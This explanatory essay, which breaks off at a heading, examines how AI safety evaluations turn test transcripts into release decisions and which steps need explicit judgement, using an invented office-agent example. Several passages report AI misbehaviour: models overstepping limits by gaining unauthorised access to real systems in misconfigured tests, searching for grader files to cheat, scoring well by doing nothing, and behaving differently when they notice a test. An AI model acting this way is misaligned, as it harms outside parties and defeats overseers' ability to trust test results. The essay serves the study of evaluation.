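# Which parts of AI safety evaluation can be formalised and which require explicit judgement

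## The three steps between a test result and a release decision

An AI safety evaluation is a set of tests of what an AI system can do or tends to do. The tests may be exam questions, practical tasks in a simulated workplace, deliberate attempts to provoke bad behaviour (red-teaming), or trials of how much the system helps a person do something dangerous. A run is one attempt by the system at one task, and its transcript records what the system read, wrote and did. A grader, which may be a person, a program or another AI model, then labels the run, for example as a leak or no leak.

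Several groups use the results of safety evaluations. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, observes that every major AI laboratory now publishes these evaluations before it deploys a new model, and that regulators have begun to treat them as the main factual basis for oversight. In the European Union, providers of the most advanced models can sign a voluntary code of practice, whose safety part is the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*. Signatories commit to evaluating their models before putting them on the market. Huo (2026), in *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, reported that Anthropic and OpenAI were expanding their use of outside evaluators, amid doubts about the science and the evaluators' independence. Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI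 Safety Decisions*, considered a fictional customer, a robot maker that wants an AI agent to write its product code. Such a firm would need a safety argument for the underlying model that it could build into its own safety argument, and developers do not currently supply one.

### Why "it passed" does not mean "release it"

A system passes a test when its result meets a threshold that someone chose for that test. The biochemist Steph Batalis remarks that most people know a bad driver who passed the driving exam. In *What Did We Actually Measure?*, Batalis (2026) recommends asking what an evaluation measured and which claims that supports. If a model spots errors planted in published laboratory protocols, the test shows that it can find such errors, but not that it can help someone rescue a failed experiment, even if the two skills overlap.

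The amount of evidence needed also depends on the decision. Palia, Gully and Brooks (2026) draw on their experience at Microsoft in *The Illusion of Evaluation*. They point out that one verified serious failure can justify a repair even when nobody knows how often the failure happens. Choosing between two versions of a product requires measuring both under matched conditions. Release may require much more: tests of real outcomes in that product, working controls, assumptions about who will use it and how, and monitoring afterwards. They conclude that no universal passing score exists. Their paper is a position piece, not a systematic study, but this conclusion needs little data because the three decisions clearly depend on different facts.

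Tests of dangerous abilities are also asymmetric, because a success proves that the system has the ability, whereas a failure may only mean that the testers did not draw it out. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) gives an old but still instructive example. In its first test on one class of software flaw, GPT-4 Turbo exploited 5% of the examples. With better tooling, it exploited 71% on the first attempt and all the examples when given several attempts.

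Finally, what is released may differ from what was tested. A release is a whole system: a model with its instructions, tools, permissions and data. According to Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026), many risks depend as much on the procedures and controls around a model as on the model itself. Yet until recently, outside evaluators often saw only the final version of the model, shortly before release.

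### An office agent

One invented example illustrates all three steps. A developer has built an office agent that reads customer records and sends email. Once released, it would handle 10,000 tasks a day. The developer wrote 120 task templates, which are test scenarios that can each produce several similar runs, and ran the agent ten times on each, for a total of 1,200 runs. The feared failure is that the agent sends a customer's record to an outsider.

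The whole test, then, comes to about an eighth of one day's work.

### From transcripts to a decision

**Data preparation** turns transcripts into counts. For the office agent, 1,200 transcripts become a table showing how many runs count, how many of those contain a leak, and which templates the leaks belong to. This requires deciding whether a run counts if the agent crashed before it sent anything, whether a former employee is an outsider, and whether it is a leak if the agent attached the record but the mail server refused the message. The grader's sources matter too. An agent's statement that it did something is weak evidence that it did, and for email Palia and colleagues would check the content, the recipient and whether the message arrived.

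**Evidence-to-claim inference** is the step from the counts to a claim about the system, such as "In ordinary use, the agent leaks a record in fewer than one in N tasks." The counts support such a claim only if the evaluator also assumes that the test tasks resemble real ones, that ten runs from one template provide more information than a single run, and that the agent behaves at work as it did under test. The result is a claim stated with its uncertainty and the conditions under which it holds.

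The reasoning from a test result to a release decision usually has several steps, and the whole argument can fail even if each step is sound. Reynolds (2026) describes how in *When Benchmark Inferences Do Not Compose*. One study tests a model alone on exam questions, and another tests lawyers working with a product built on some model. Because both studies use the term "legal reasoning", readers combine them, although the first study's conclusion is not the second one's premise. Vendors of legal-research tools advertised their products as free of hallucination (invented content) based on how they had built them. A later evaluation found hallucinations in more than 17% of queries.

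**Acceptance judgement** is the decision whether the remaining risk is low enough to release the system. It depends on the claim and on information that no test of the agent can supply, such as how badly a leak would hurt the customer, what the firm gains from the agent, and what would catch a leak before it did damage. The possible decisions are to release the system, release it with limits, repair and test it again, or stop. The decision should be recorded with its reasons, its conditions and the name of whoever made it.

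The European Commission's code separates the last two steps. One commitment requires signatories to estimate the probability and severity of each harm, and another requires them to determine whether the risk is acceptable. They must also give the regulator a detailed justification for going ahead and name the foreseeable conditions under which it would no longer hold. The code formalises the order of work but does not specify how much risk is acceptable. As the Georgetown research centre CSET explains, providers set that level themselves, and must do so in advance so that they cannot change it when a release is at stake.

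Engineers have recently proposed similar separations. Srivastava (2026), in *R-BED*, keeps separate records for the test result, the assessment of the evidence and the deployment decision. This prevents a pass from being treated as enough to establish a claim, or an established claim as enough to authorise a release. *READY or Not* (2026) stores measured evidence apart from assumptions about deployment, so that several analyses can use the same measurements. *EIO-Agents* (2026) likewise treats evidence, claims, scores and decisions as different kinds of object. The separation makes a decision easier to check, but whether it leads to better decisions is still open, and Srivastava states that nobody has tested R-BED empirically.

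### Rules, calculations and proofs

Formalising part of a step means reducing it to a rule, a calculation or a proof that other people can repeat with the same result. Each form offers a quite different kind of assurance.

A repeatable rule determines what to do with each case. *AgentS4D* (2026), a set of tests for agents that work with a user's files and tools, has a good one. The testers list the signs of unsafe behaviour for each case before the run starts. If any sign turns up in the agent's messages, commands or files, the run is unsafe, even if the agent finished its task perfectly. If none turns up, the testers label the run "safe" only if the records are complete enough to justify it, and "inconclusive" otherwise. Rules can also govern releases. For example, the formula in *AGO AI Quality Gate* (2026) never counts a missing result as a pass.

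A rule provides consistency. If the list of signs omits one way of leaking a record, everyone who follows the list will miss that leak and still agree with each other. Srivastava says that R-BED's own rules "check a record, not the world".

The result of a calculation depends on its assumptions. If a system fails in 1% of tasks, the chance that it gets through 299 runs in a row without failing is 0.99^299, or just under 5%. So an evaluator who has seen 299 runs and no failures can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 1%. This assumes that the runs are independent and that the test tasks come from the same mix as the real ones, and the evaluator can't check either assumption by arithmetic alone.

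A proof establishes a statement for every case its premises cover. Kaur proves one that matters for every evaluation: without an assumption linking test tasks to real tasks, a clean test puts no upper limit on the failure rate in use. For example, a system might fail on only one kind of task, which is so rare among the test tasks that it will almost certainly never come up, but which makes up nearly all of the real work. The system will then almost certainly pass the test and fail almost every time in use. Adding runs does not solve the problem, because for any number of runs, some kind of task could be rare enough to be missed. The proof shows that some linking assumption is necessary, but not that any particular one is true.

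Proofs can also give favourable results, mostly about the ordinary software around a model. One of Srivastava's sample claims is that a server rejects refunds above a limit whatever the model writes. An engineer might prove this about the server's code, but someone would still have to decide what the limit should be and judge whether money can leave by another route.

Kaur is more ambitious, and holds that the boundary between what an evaluation can and cannot support is "calculable rather than merely a matter of judgment". The calculation extends to the release decision. Let L be the cost of releasing an unsafe system divided by the cost of a needless delay. Releasing is then the better bet once the odds that the system is unsafe have fallen to 1/L. If those odds stood at O before the test, a clean result has to multiply them by a factor of

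τ = 1 / (L × O)

or less. Take a regulator who thinks an unsafe release a hundred times as costly as a delay and who starts from even odds. Then τ is 1/100. If "unsafe" means a failure rate of 1% and "acceptable" means half that, reaching τ takes 915 independent clean trials. For an unsafe rate of 0.1% it takes 9,204, and for 0.01% it takes 92,097.

This reasoning is valid, and its result is useful to know before paying for a test. But the regulator supplied the figure of a hundred and the even odds, and someone also chose which failure rate to call unsafe. Using the formula doesn't remove the need for judgement, but it helps by making these choices explicit inputs that a reader can find and dispute.

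### Judgement on and off the record

An explicit judgement is a choice that no rule settles, written down with its reasons and the name of whoever made it. A hidden judgement is the same sort of choice made without a record, so readers see a number and take it for a plain fact. Hidden judgements need not be dishonest, since often the person did not notice they were making a choice.

Anthropic's model card for Claude 2, an early model, reported that the model had given a response more harmful than a standard refusal on four of 328 test prompts. Anthropic had sampled five responses to each prompt, so the graders scored 1,640 responses, but the four is a count of prompts. As Kaur points out, users receive responses, so the rate relevant to release is the rate per response, and the card does not give the count needed to calculate it. Counting prompts is a valid way to answer a different question,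 but a reader in a hurry would not know that someone had chosen it. In a preliminary review of nine public documents from leading developers, Kaur found only one harm rate with both an exact numerator and an exact denominator.

*Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) takes up the same problem from the evaluator's side. Cotra, who worked on an incident investigation published by the evaluation group METR, argues that outsiders will generally have to trust that evaluators are not lying, but should as far as possible be able to read the evidence and reach their own view rather than rely on evaluators' judgement calls. Cotra considers companies' current safety claims too general and imprecise for anyone to verify or disprove. Openness has limits, and the METR report left out its prompts and code.

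A plan can specify in advance when a decision passes from a rule to a person. In an engineering case from *Dependable AI-Assisted Engineering* (2026), the calculated stresses looked favourable, but the required evidence that the calculation had converged (settled on a stable answer) was missing. The procedure withheld a pass and referred the matter for adjudication, and nobody loosened a threshold to avoid the referral. Another item also went to adjudication, even though the evidence supported it, because the plan had reserved that decision from the start.

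A signature is worth little if the signer does not understand the system. Barrett and colleagues propose that decision-makers write a statement of their own understanding, back it with evidence that they can explain, predict and challenge the safety argument, and list what they do not understand and say whether it matters. Barrett and colleagues have drafted tests for this but have not yet tried them on anyone.

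For the office agent, somebody must say who counts as an outsider, whether 120 templates represent 10,000 tasks a day well enough, and how many leaked records a year would be too many. Which of these choices can a team leave to a rule or formula, and which does somebody have to make?

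## Writing the claim before the tests are run

The team makes several of those choices before the first run, when it writes down what it hopes to show. The office agent's developer initially worries that the agent might leak customer records. No test could refute that statement, because "might" is compatible with any result. A claim has to be specific enough that some result would count against it. Writing it before testing also prevents the team from shaping it to fit the results.

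Many published tests skip this step. *Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety* (Hong, She and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 80 sets of security and safety tests for AI agents. In 61%, the designers stated no requirement on the agent's behaviour. In another 24%, they gave only a broad goal, such as refusing "anything unsafe", without defining "unsafe". Only the remaining 15% had requirements that someone could check against a record of the agent's actions, such as a rule that an airline's agent cannot help with a flight if the passenger has already flown any part of it.

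### From a worry to a claim

*Making AI Evaluation Deployment-Relevant Through Context Specification* (Holmes, Lacerda and Schwartz, 2026) describes a procedure for turning concerns about an AI system into properties a test can measure. The people who will choose, use or live with the system say what matters to them. The evaluators then turn each concern into a construct, a named property defined well enough to observe. In the paper's invented example, a rail operator wants an AI tool to rank job applicants. Someone asks whether employees will rely on the tool too much and lose their skills, and the evaluators name this construct "over-reliance". They write down how it could arise (screeners short of time accept the top-ranked candidates by default) and what would reveal it, such as how often screeners override the ranking.

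The result is a short document, the Context Brief, which covers the people involved, the points where they make decisions, the constraints they work under and what is still unknown. It also separates questions answerable by a computer test from those that require observing people at work. Over-reliance requires observation because a test of the ranking model alone doesn't include a screener working in a hurry.

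For the office agent, an evaluator who spent an hour with the clerks might learn that they approve the agent's drafts unread at the end of the day, or that outside contractors have company email addresses. Neither fact would show up in a transcript. Holmes and colleagues have not yet applied the procedure to a real deployment, and they warn that it relies on internal documents, which are often incomplete or out of date.

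### The fields of a claim

A claim has to identify the system it covers. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2025) separates a system's identity (its name, version and any further training) from its operational context (its settings, tools, computing budget and means of access). The claim about the office agent has to cover both, because the developer will release the whole system, not just the model. If the team tests the agent with a safeguard switched off but releases it with the safeguard on, the claim should record that difference.

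The next field records who uses the system and where. Engineers of self-driving vehicles call the conditions a vehicle is designed for its operational design domain. *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (2026) extends the idea to AI systems in general, on the grounds that without such a description nobody can tell when a system is being used outside the conditions in which it behaves as intended.

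When the worry is misuse, the setting includes an adversary. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga et al., 2025) proposes a reporting standard for tests of chemical and biological abilities. It asks for the type of attacker, the route of misuse and the AI ability that would help. Its sample entry describes a small group with at most an undergraduate science degree and about $15,000. The office agent's team has to decide whether its claim covers a clerk's honest mistake or an outsider who hides instructions in an incoming email. The two could produce very different leak rates, so each needs its own claim.

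The claim also needs to specify the harm and its severity. A leak could be one phone number sent to a supplier or a full account history sent to a stranger. The team can define levels of severity and write a claim for each. If it leaves severity undefined, readers will assume different levels. The same problem arises with the undefined term "severe harm" in a Google DeepMind safety case.

A claim about a rate should state the unit and the period it covers. At 10,000 tasks a day, one leak in 10,000 tasks means about one leak a day, while one in a million means about one every hundred days. The period matters because a model's behaviour changes during use. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) tracked 20 kinds of misbehaviour in OpenAI's ChatGPT. For the typical kind, the rate varied more during one model's time in service than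 from one model to the next, although changes to the models' instructions may explain some of this. The paper's forecasts covered a period fixed in advance, from 7 to 21 days after release.

The last field lists what would make the claim lapse. Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems*, point out that many applications run on a model that another company maintains and may update without notice. After an update, the system in use may no longer be the one the team assessed. *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required* (2026) treats every guarantee that depended on the certified conditions as void once the system operates outside them.

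With all its fields filled in, the office agent's claim might be:

> In its first three months, version 1.0 of the agent will send a customer's record to an outsider in fewer than one in N tasks. This claim applies to the agent with its current instructions, tools and permissions, used by the customer's own staff for routine office work. It covers honest mistakes, not attacks, and lapses if anyone changes the model, the tools or the group of users.

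The value of N depends on how much risk is acceptable, which is a separate decision.

### A ladder of claims

The same worry can lead to a modest or an ambitious claim. For the office agent, there are four main options, from weakest to strongest.

| Claim | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|
| The team saw no leak in the test | Complete transcripts of the 1,200 runs and a rule for recognising a leak |
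| On tasks like these, leaks are rarer than one in N | The same, plus a calculation and reasons to treat the runs as a fair sample of a described set of tasks |
| In use, leaks are rarer than one in N | The same, plus evidence that the test resembles real work, ideally with a check after release |
| A leak cannot happen | Software that blocks the action, and a proof or inspection showing that no route avoids the block |

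"The team saw no leak" reports what happened in the 1,200 runs. It can be wrong if the grader missed a leak, but it implies nothing about whether another run would leak.

If the claim says "on tasks like these", the team has to describe the tasks. The developer wrote all 120 templates, so strictly the claim covers only the kind of task this developer would think of writing. A team that drew its templates at random from a log of real requests could use the same arithmetic to make a more useful claim.

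A claim about how a model behaves in use needs evidence from real use. Williams and colleagues took real conversations with an earlier model, kept everything up to a user's message, and had the new model write the next reply. They counted misbehaviour in those replies to forecast its rate, then ran the same graders on real traffic after release. They made 60 comparisons, 40 of them in hindsight, and the forecasts were generally within a factor of two to five of the real rates. The worst forecast for the newest model, GPT-5.4, was too low by a factor of 21. The misbehaviour was using the browser tool as a calculator while behaving as if it had run a search. The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, and the real rate was 35.2. A team with 120 invented templates should leave a wide margin, since a developer with over a million real conversations can miss by that much.

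No number of runs can show that a leak cannot happen. In one set of customer-service tests, Hong and colleagues found that replacing GPT-4o with GPT-5 cut the share of runs that broke a requirement from 52% to 20%. That is a large improvement, but even a rate of zero would describe only the runs tested. They also found that, across three sets of tests, ordinary software could enforce 74% of the requirements by blocking the forbidden action, nearly always with simple checks.

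The office agent's mail program could, for example, reject any message that carries a record file to an address outside an approved list. The team could then claim that the agent cannot email a record file to an unlisted address, but not that it cannot leak a record, because it could still type the customer's details into the message. A claim that something cannot happen usually covers a narrower event than the original worry, so the team will still need a rate for other kinds of leak.

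### Construct validity

Every claim on the ladder uses the word "leak", so the test needs a way to measure leaking. Counting the record files attached to outside emails, for instance, would miss details typed into the emails themselves. Construct validity is the degree to which a measure captures the property a claim is about. The idea comes from psychology, and *The Benchmark Trap* (2026) traces it to a 1955 paper by Cronbach and Meehl on attributes that nobody can measure directly.

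*EvalSafetyGap* (2026) lists several kinds of evidence for the claim. One is coverage, which for the office agent means that the templates include attachments, typed details and shared links. Another is agreement with related measures, such as the verdicts of a person who reads the transcripts. A third is prediction, which means that versions that leak more in the test should also leak more in real use.

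Khan and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Safety Benchmarks as Measurement Instruments*, showed how much the choice of measure matters. They had 13 models answer five well-known sets of harmful requests, each with its own automatic scorer, and then ran every scorer on every set of answers. For one set, its own scorer, which counts almost any answer to a forbidden question as unsafe, labelled 97% of the answers unsafe. The other four labelled about 45%, 35%, 29% and 12% of the same answers unsafe, with the lowest figure coming from a scorer that requires specific harmful details.

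All five percentages are calculated correctly, but arithmetic can't determine which of them is the share of "unsafe" answers. Somebody has to choose one and explain why, because the right choice depends on what the reader is worried about. A firm that fears embarrassment may care about any engagement with a forbidden question, whereas one that fears giving practical help to criminals may care only about usable detail.

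If two sets of requests measure the same harm, they should rank the models in a similar order. The rankings agreed least on privacy, the harm that matters for the office agent. Their average correlation was 0.29 for privacy and 0.84 for fraud, where 1 means identical order. Khan and Hadfield-Menell call this analysis exploratory because they matched categories by their labels. Questions put to a chatbot are also quite different from an agent sending email. Even so, "the agent protects privacy" would be a poor claim to test, and "the agent sends a record to an outsider" is a much better one.

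*The Benchmark Trap* cites a review of 445 sets of tests, more than half of which either used a contested definition of what they measured or did not define it at all.

### Descriptive claims and "safe enough"

None of the four claims on the ladder states that the agent is safe enough to release. *NeurIPS Should Require Reproducibility Standards for Frontier AI Safety Claims* (Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues, 2026) bases its proposal for a leading machine-learning conference on the distinction between descriptive claims, which report a result such as a score, and normative claims, which assert that a model is safe enough or its safeguards adequate. A claim is normative if the paper's abstract, conclusion and policy implications argue for a release, for the adequacy of safeguards, or that a model is above or below a danger threshold. The paper would then have to give reviewers the material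 needed to check the claim, and the proposal sets out five main types of such material.

| Type of claim | Example | Material needed to check it |
|---|---|---|
| Harmlessness evaluation | The model refuses 94% of harmful prompts in a public test | Prompts, judging procedure, model version, scoring rubric |
| Alignment reduction | Training cut toxic outputs by 80% | Training settings, the model that scored outputs in training, evaluation pipeline, the original model |
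| Red-team summary | Outside testers found no help with weapons of mass destruction above a threshold | Test protocol, the threshold and its rationale, scope of the test set |
| Controllability | The model refuses 99% of attempts to get round its safeguards | The attempts, the written principles used in training, rubric, model version |
| Risk-card summary | The model poses low risk to critical infrastructure | Scope, method, raters' qualifications, scoring criteria |

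Some of this material is too dangerous to publish, but the authors could show it to a confidential panel. If they cannot do that either, the claim may stay in the paper as context, but they must not use it to support a conclusion that the model is below a threshold or fit for release.

The rule is easy to apply because it depends on how authors use a number. "Refuses 94% of harmful prompts" is descriptive until someone uses it to justify a release. Applying the rule shows when someone is claiming that a system is safe enough, but not whether 94% is enough.

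### What a form can check, and what it cannot

A team can formalise much of this work, because the fields make a template and anyone can check whether the team has filled it in. STREAM has 28 criteria, and a reviewer gives full, half or no credit for each. One criterion is that the report states which scores would show that a dangerous ability is present or absent, and whether the evaluators set those scores before or after the test. McCaslin and colleagues say that a report can meet the standard even if the tests it describes are badly flawed.

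Vishwarupe and colleagues make a small slip in their worked example, writing that training "reduces" the refusal rate from 71% to 94%. A completeness check would still pass this claim, because it has a named test set, a percentage change and a confidence interval.

A team can also preregister its work, which means filing its claim and methods with a date stamp before it sees the results. In *Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026), Gringras describes the practice as "virtually non-existent in AI safety evaluation". Williams and colleagues are an exception, and their record lets readers tell which changes they made before seeing the results. They registered forecasts for GPT-5.4 on 6 March 2026, before its release. They later improved their method and filed new forecasts on 20 April, a day before anyone on the team looked at the outcomes. After looking, they found and corrected mistakes in their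 comparison figures.

One of their hypotheses was that their forecasts would beat those based on OpenAI's existing tests. The probability of getting a result this favourable by luck was 13% with the March forecasts, 0.6% with the April forecasts and 4.7% after the corrections. The versions are dated, so a reader can see all three figures and knows that the last one came after the team had seen the answers.

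Registration is weaker if the team has already tried many versions in private. *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (2026) therefore includes a template for reporting how many prompts the researchers tested first, since they may have registered the one that gave the result they expected. *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (2026) went further and fixed its data, settings and exclusion rules before the models it would test existed. The office agent's developer could do the same by registering the claim, the templates and the definition of a leak before building the final version.

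Choosing which harms to list on the form requires judgement. The developer began with leaks, but the customer's staff might worry more about an agent that deletes records. Holmes and colleagues advise consulting the people who stand to lose from the choice of criteria. This lengthens the list, but someone still has to decide where it ends. Rating severity also requires judgement. A team can write a scale that ranks a leaked phone number below a leaked bank statement, and any grader can then apply it, but someone still has to decide whether a thousand phone numbers are worse than one bank statement and sign their name to that decision.

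## Preparing the data: which runs count and how they are labelled

After writing down the claim, the team has to decide how to run the agent, which runs to count and how to label each one. For the office agent, these choices determine whether the test shows two leaks or none.

*Building strong safety evaluations* (2026), Anthropic's advice on designing, running and reporting such tests, reduces a safety evaluation to one question: "Given a specific input, did the model do the right thing?" Anthropic adds that when it calls a model safer than its predecessor, it means that the model scored better on a set of tests someone built. The claim therefore depends on every choice that went into the score.

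### Elicitation settings

Capability elicitation means trying to get a system to show its full ability. Testers choose its tools, the number of attempts and the wording of the prompts, and small differences can matter. Anthropic's *Challenges in evaluating AI systems* (2023) reported that trivial formatting changes to a multiple-choice test, such as writing (1) instead of (A), could shift accuracy by about 5%. Some laboratories also raised their models' scores by giving them worked examples or room to reason step by step. One shared set of tests gave a misleading picture of Claude because it used the same prompt format for every company's models, and Anthropic had trained Claude on a different one. Those models are long out of date, but an agent with a dozen tools has far more settings that testers can get wrong than a multiple-choice test.

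The right settings depend on the claim. To claim that a system lacks a dangerous ability, testers need the strongest setup that a determined user could put together. *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims* argues that companies fall short of this and publish too little for outsiders to tell by how much. No calculation shows that testers have tried hard enough, so somebody has to decide when to stop. They can at least record the hours spent, the attempts allowed and how much the last few improvements added.

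The claim about the office agent concerns what it tends to do, and Anthropic uses this focus on tendencies to distinguish safety evaluations from tests of specific capabilities. The team should therefore test the agent with the settings customers will get: the same instructions, tools and permissions, and one attempt per task. If a special prompt made the agent more careful during the test, the measured leak rate would not apply to the product customers use.

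### Runs with a broken tool

In 120 runs, from 12 of the 120 templates, the agent hit a broken tool, and two of those runs ended in a leak. In another 80 runs, from eight other templates, the agent remarked that it was being tested, and it leaked nothing. The remaining 1,000 runs contain no confirmed leak. The team could apply any of four rules.

| Rule | Runs counted | Leaks | Leak rate |
|---|---|---|---|
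| Count every run | 1,200 | 2 | 0.17% |
| Exclude runs with the broken tool | 1,080 | 0 | 0% |
| Exclude runs where the agent remarked on the test | 1,120 | 2 | 0.18% |
| Exclude both groups | 1,000 | 0 | 0% |

The leaks disappear only when the team excludes the runs with the broken tool. The argument for excluding those runs is that the developer doesn't plan to release an agent with a broken tool. If the fault was in the test equipment, customers may never encounter a similar one.

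The argument for keeping the runs with the broken tool is that tools break in offices too. The agent leaked once in every 60 of these runs and never in the other 1,080. If a tool failed in one in a hundred real tasks and the agent leaked at the same rate in those tasks, it would leak one or two records a day.

A reasonable rule would exclude a run if the fault was in equipment that exists only for the test, such as a simulated mail server, and count it if the fault was in a part that ships with the agent. Whoever applies the rule can work from the error log without knowing which runs leaked.

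Somebody should still read the invalid runs. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' real systems during cybersecurity tests. The models' instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the open internet. The runs were invalid as tests of hacking skill, but a team that deleted them unread would have deleted the evidence of these incidents.

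Anthropic also had trouble finding all the affected runs. Its first scan, of roughly 141,000 transcripts, missed a set that contained the fourth incident. It then searched roughly 481 million transcripts and found no other case as serious. A small team can guard against missing runs by checking that the runs counted and the runs excluded add up to the runs started, and by recording a reason for each exclusion.

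The team could also repair the fault and repeat the runs. Anthropic did something similar with BrowseComp, a test of finding facts on the web, in its report on Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic found 11 problems that the model had solved in unintended ways, blocked the sources that gave the answers away, and ran those problems again. The model still solved eight of them, and its score fell from 86.81% to 86.57%. Marking all 11 as wrong would have lowered the score to about 85.9%.

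If the office agent's team reruns any templates, it should rerun all 12. Repeating just the two runs that leaked would give the agent a second chance only where it had failed.

### Cheating, doing nothing and noticing the test

An agent cheats when it gets a good result without doing the task as intended. Hobbhahn (2025), in *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, described models that searched during tests for files with names like "grader.py", which might hold the script that marks their work. Counting a cheat as a success in a test of ability overstates what the system can do, while excluding the run from a test of behaviour hides a finding. A separate label for cheating lets the team treat these runs differently in the two kinds of test.

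An agent that does nothing can also get a good score. *Measurement Without Validity* (Caban, 2026), a critique of how researchers score AI agents, cites a study in which agents that did nothing passed 38% of a set of airline-booking tasks. In 2023, Anthropic found that some of its models had got a perfect score on a test of social bias because they weren't answering the questions. An office agent that stalls on every task will never leak a record, so the team should report how many tasks the agent completed alongside the number of leaks.

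In the 80 runs where the agent remarked on the test, it may have behaved better than usual because it knew it was being tested. This recognition is called evaluation awareness. Hobbhahn reported that covert harmful behaviour became more common when researchers removed this awareness. A clean result from those 80 runs is therefore weak evidence, which is a reason to exclude them.

The argument against excluding runs in which the model remarks on being tested is that such remarks are a poor marker of awareness, since a model can recognise a test without mentioning it. For one of its audits, Anthropic chose its main case studies from transcripts in which the model did not say it was being tested, and called this precaution "far from enough". Researchers can also look for signs of awareness in a model's internal activity. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema,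 2026) discusses such a check on Claude Mythos 5.2. A score of 6 or more out of 10 meant that the check connected the model's awareness to a particular choice it made. Excluding every transcript with such a score would discard 43% of the audit transcripts.

A cautious team could count every leak, whether or not the agent remarked on being tested, but count a clean run as evidence of safety only if the agent made no such remark. This rule is deliberately biased against the agent, and the team should say so in its report.

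### Correcting for the grader's mistakes

A program that checks each recipient's address takes little compute and grades consistently, but it catches only the cases its author anticipated. An AI model can read whole transcripts instead, but it makes mistakes, so someone has to measure its error rate.

*Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) gives error rates for a grader in real use. After each reply, Claude assesses whether the conversation involves a harmful request. On Claude Fable 5, these self-assessments flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger AI classifier flagged, with a false-alarm rate of 1%. The 78% measures agreement with that classifier, so the share of truly harmful conversations caught could be higher or lower.

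Two numbers describe a grader's errors. Sensitivity is the share of real leaks that it flags, and specificity is the share of clean runs that it leaves unflagged. To estimate them, people carefully label a sample of runs, called a calibration set, and compare their labels with the grader's. The flags come partly from real leaks and partly from false alarms:

flagged rate = sensitivity × true rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true rate)

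Solving for the true rate gives

true rate = (flagged rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) recommends this correction for AI graders and credits it to Rogan and Gladen, who published it in 1978.

The office agent's grader flagged six of the 1,000 runs left after both exclusions. Its sensitivity is 0.90 and its specificity is 0.995, so the estimated leak rate is

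(0.006 + 0.995 − 1) / (0.90 + 0.995 − 1) = 0.001 / 0.895

or about 0.11%. The grader wrongly flags 0.5% of clean runs, so about five of the six flags should be false alarms, leaving about one real leak.

People then read the six transcripts and find no real leak. This is better evidence about those six runs than the formula gives, so the team reports no confirmed leaks in 1,000 runs. The other 994 could still contain a leak, because the grader misses one in ten. It would probably have flagged a leak if there had been one, provided that the 0.90 detection rate holds for that kind of leak. To check for missed leaks, people would have to read some of the unflagged runs.

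The correction is fragile when failures are rare. With four flags instead of six, the estimated leak rate would have been minus 0.11%, an impossible value that arises when there are fewer flags than expected false alarms. The estimate also depends heavily on the specificity. If the figure of 0.995 came from one false alarm in 200 clean runs, a second false alarm would have lowered it to 0.990 and, with six flags, the estimated leak rate to minus 0.45%.

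*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that the correction also becomes unstable when sensitivity + specificity − 1 is small, which happens when the grader does little better than guessing. A team can reuse one calibration for several models only if the grader has the same error rates on each. The correction's margin of error in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) is calculated on the assumption that the calibration set and the test runs are independent samples. A team that calibrated its grader on the test transcripts would break that assumption.

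### When qualified people disagree

The quality of the calibration set depends on the people who label it, and experts can disagree widely. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback in Mental Health AI* (Jafari, Rust and colleagues, 2026), three certified psychiatrists rated the same 360 answers from four AI models to invented messages about mental health. They scored each answer from 1 to 5 on eight qualities, including the severity of possible harm, after practising with the scales together for 90 minutes.

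Jafari and colleagues measured agreement with the intraclass correlation, roughly the share of variation in ratings that comes from real differences between the answers. The correlation ranged from 0.087 to 0.295 across the eight qualities, and under a common guideline, anything below 0.40 is poor. The psychiatrists disagreed more about answers on suicide and self-harm than about those on attention disorders.

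Agreement was lowest on "boundaries", which measured how clearly an answer stated the AI's limits. One psychiatrist gave 332 of the 360 answers a 2, and explained in an interview that a high mark required the answer to remind the user that it came from an AI and not a professional. Another was satisfied if the answer did not claim to be therapy and suggested professional help. Both understood the scale but disagreed about what an AI should do.

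Jafari and colleagues doubt that further discussion would settle such disagreements, because one psychiatrist would have to give up a defensible view of good care. They may be right, but a developer could still settle the label, for example by requiring every answer to state that it comes from an AI. The raters would then probably agree on nearly every case, but whoever wrote the rule would have made the judgement for them, without showing which psychiatrist was right.

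The study had only three raters, all psychiatrists trained in the United States. They rated each answer once, so the study can't show how consistently each psychiatrist would rate the same answer. Jafari and colleagues present it as proof that such disagreement exists, not as an estimate of how common it is.

Raters in mental health can agree much more when the question is narrower. In *How LLMs Respond to Escalating Delusions* (2026), four raters judged AI models' replies to a user's worsening delusions. The intraclass correlation was 0.82 for the main measure, the stage of recognition the model had reached, but only 0.28 for psychoeducation (explaining a condition to the person who has it). *Using Large Language Models to Measure Symptom Severity in Patients At Risk* (2025) cites an earlier figure of 0.70 for clinicians using an established scale of psychiatric symptoms.

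Caban found a similar pattern in published research. Caban and three AI models each read 55 papers on evaluating agents. They agreed closely on whether a paper reported a measure of agreement corrected for chance, and 26 papers did not. But their estimates of the share of papers whose measure did not suit the design ranged from 61% to 84%. Caban chose the papers to cover known kinds of failure, so neither result is a rate for the whole field.

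### What agreement statistics show

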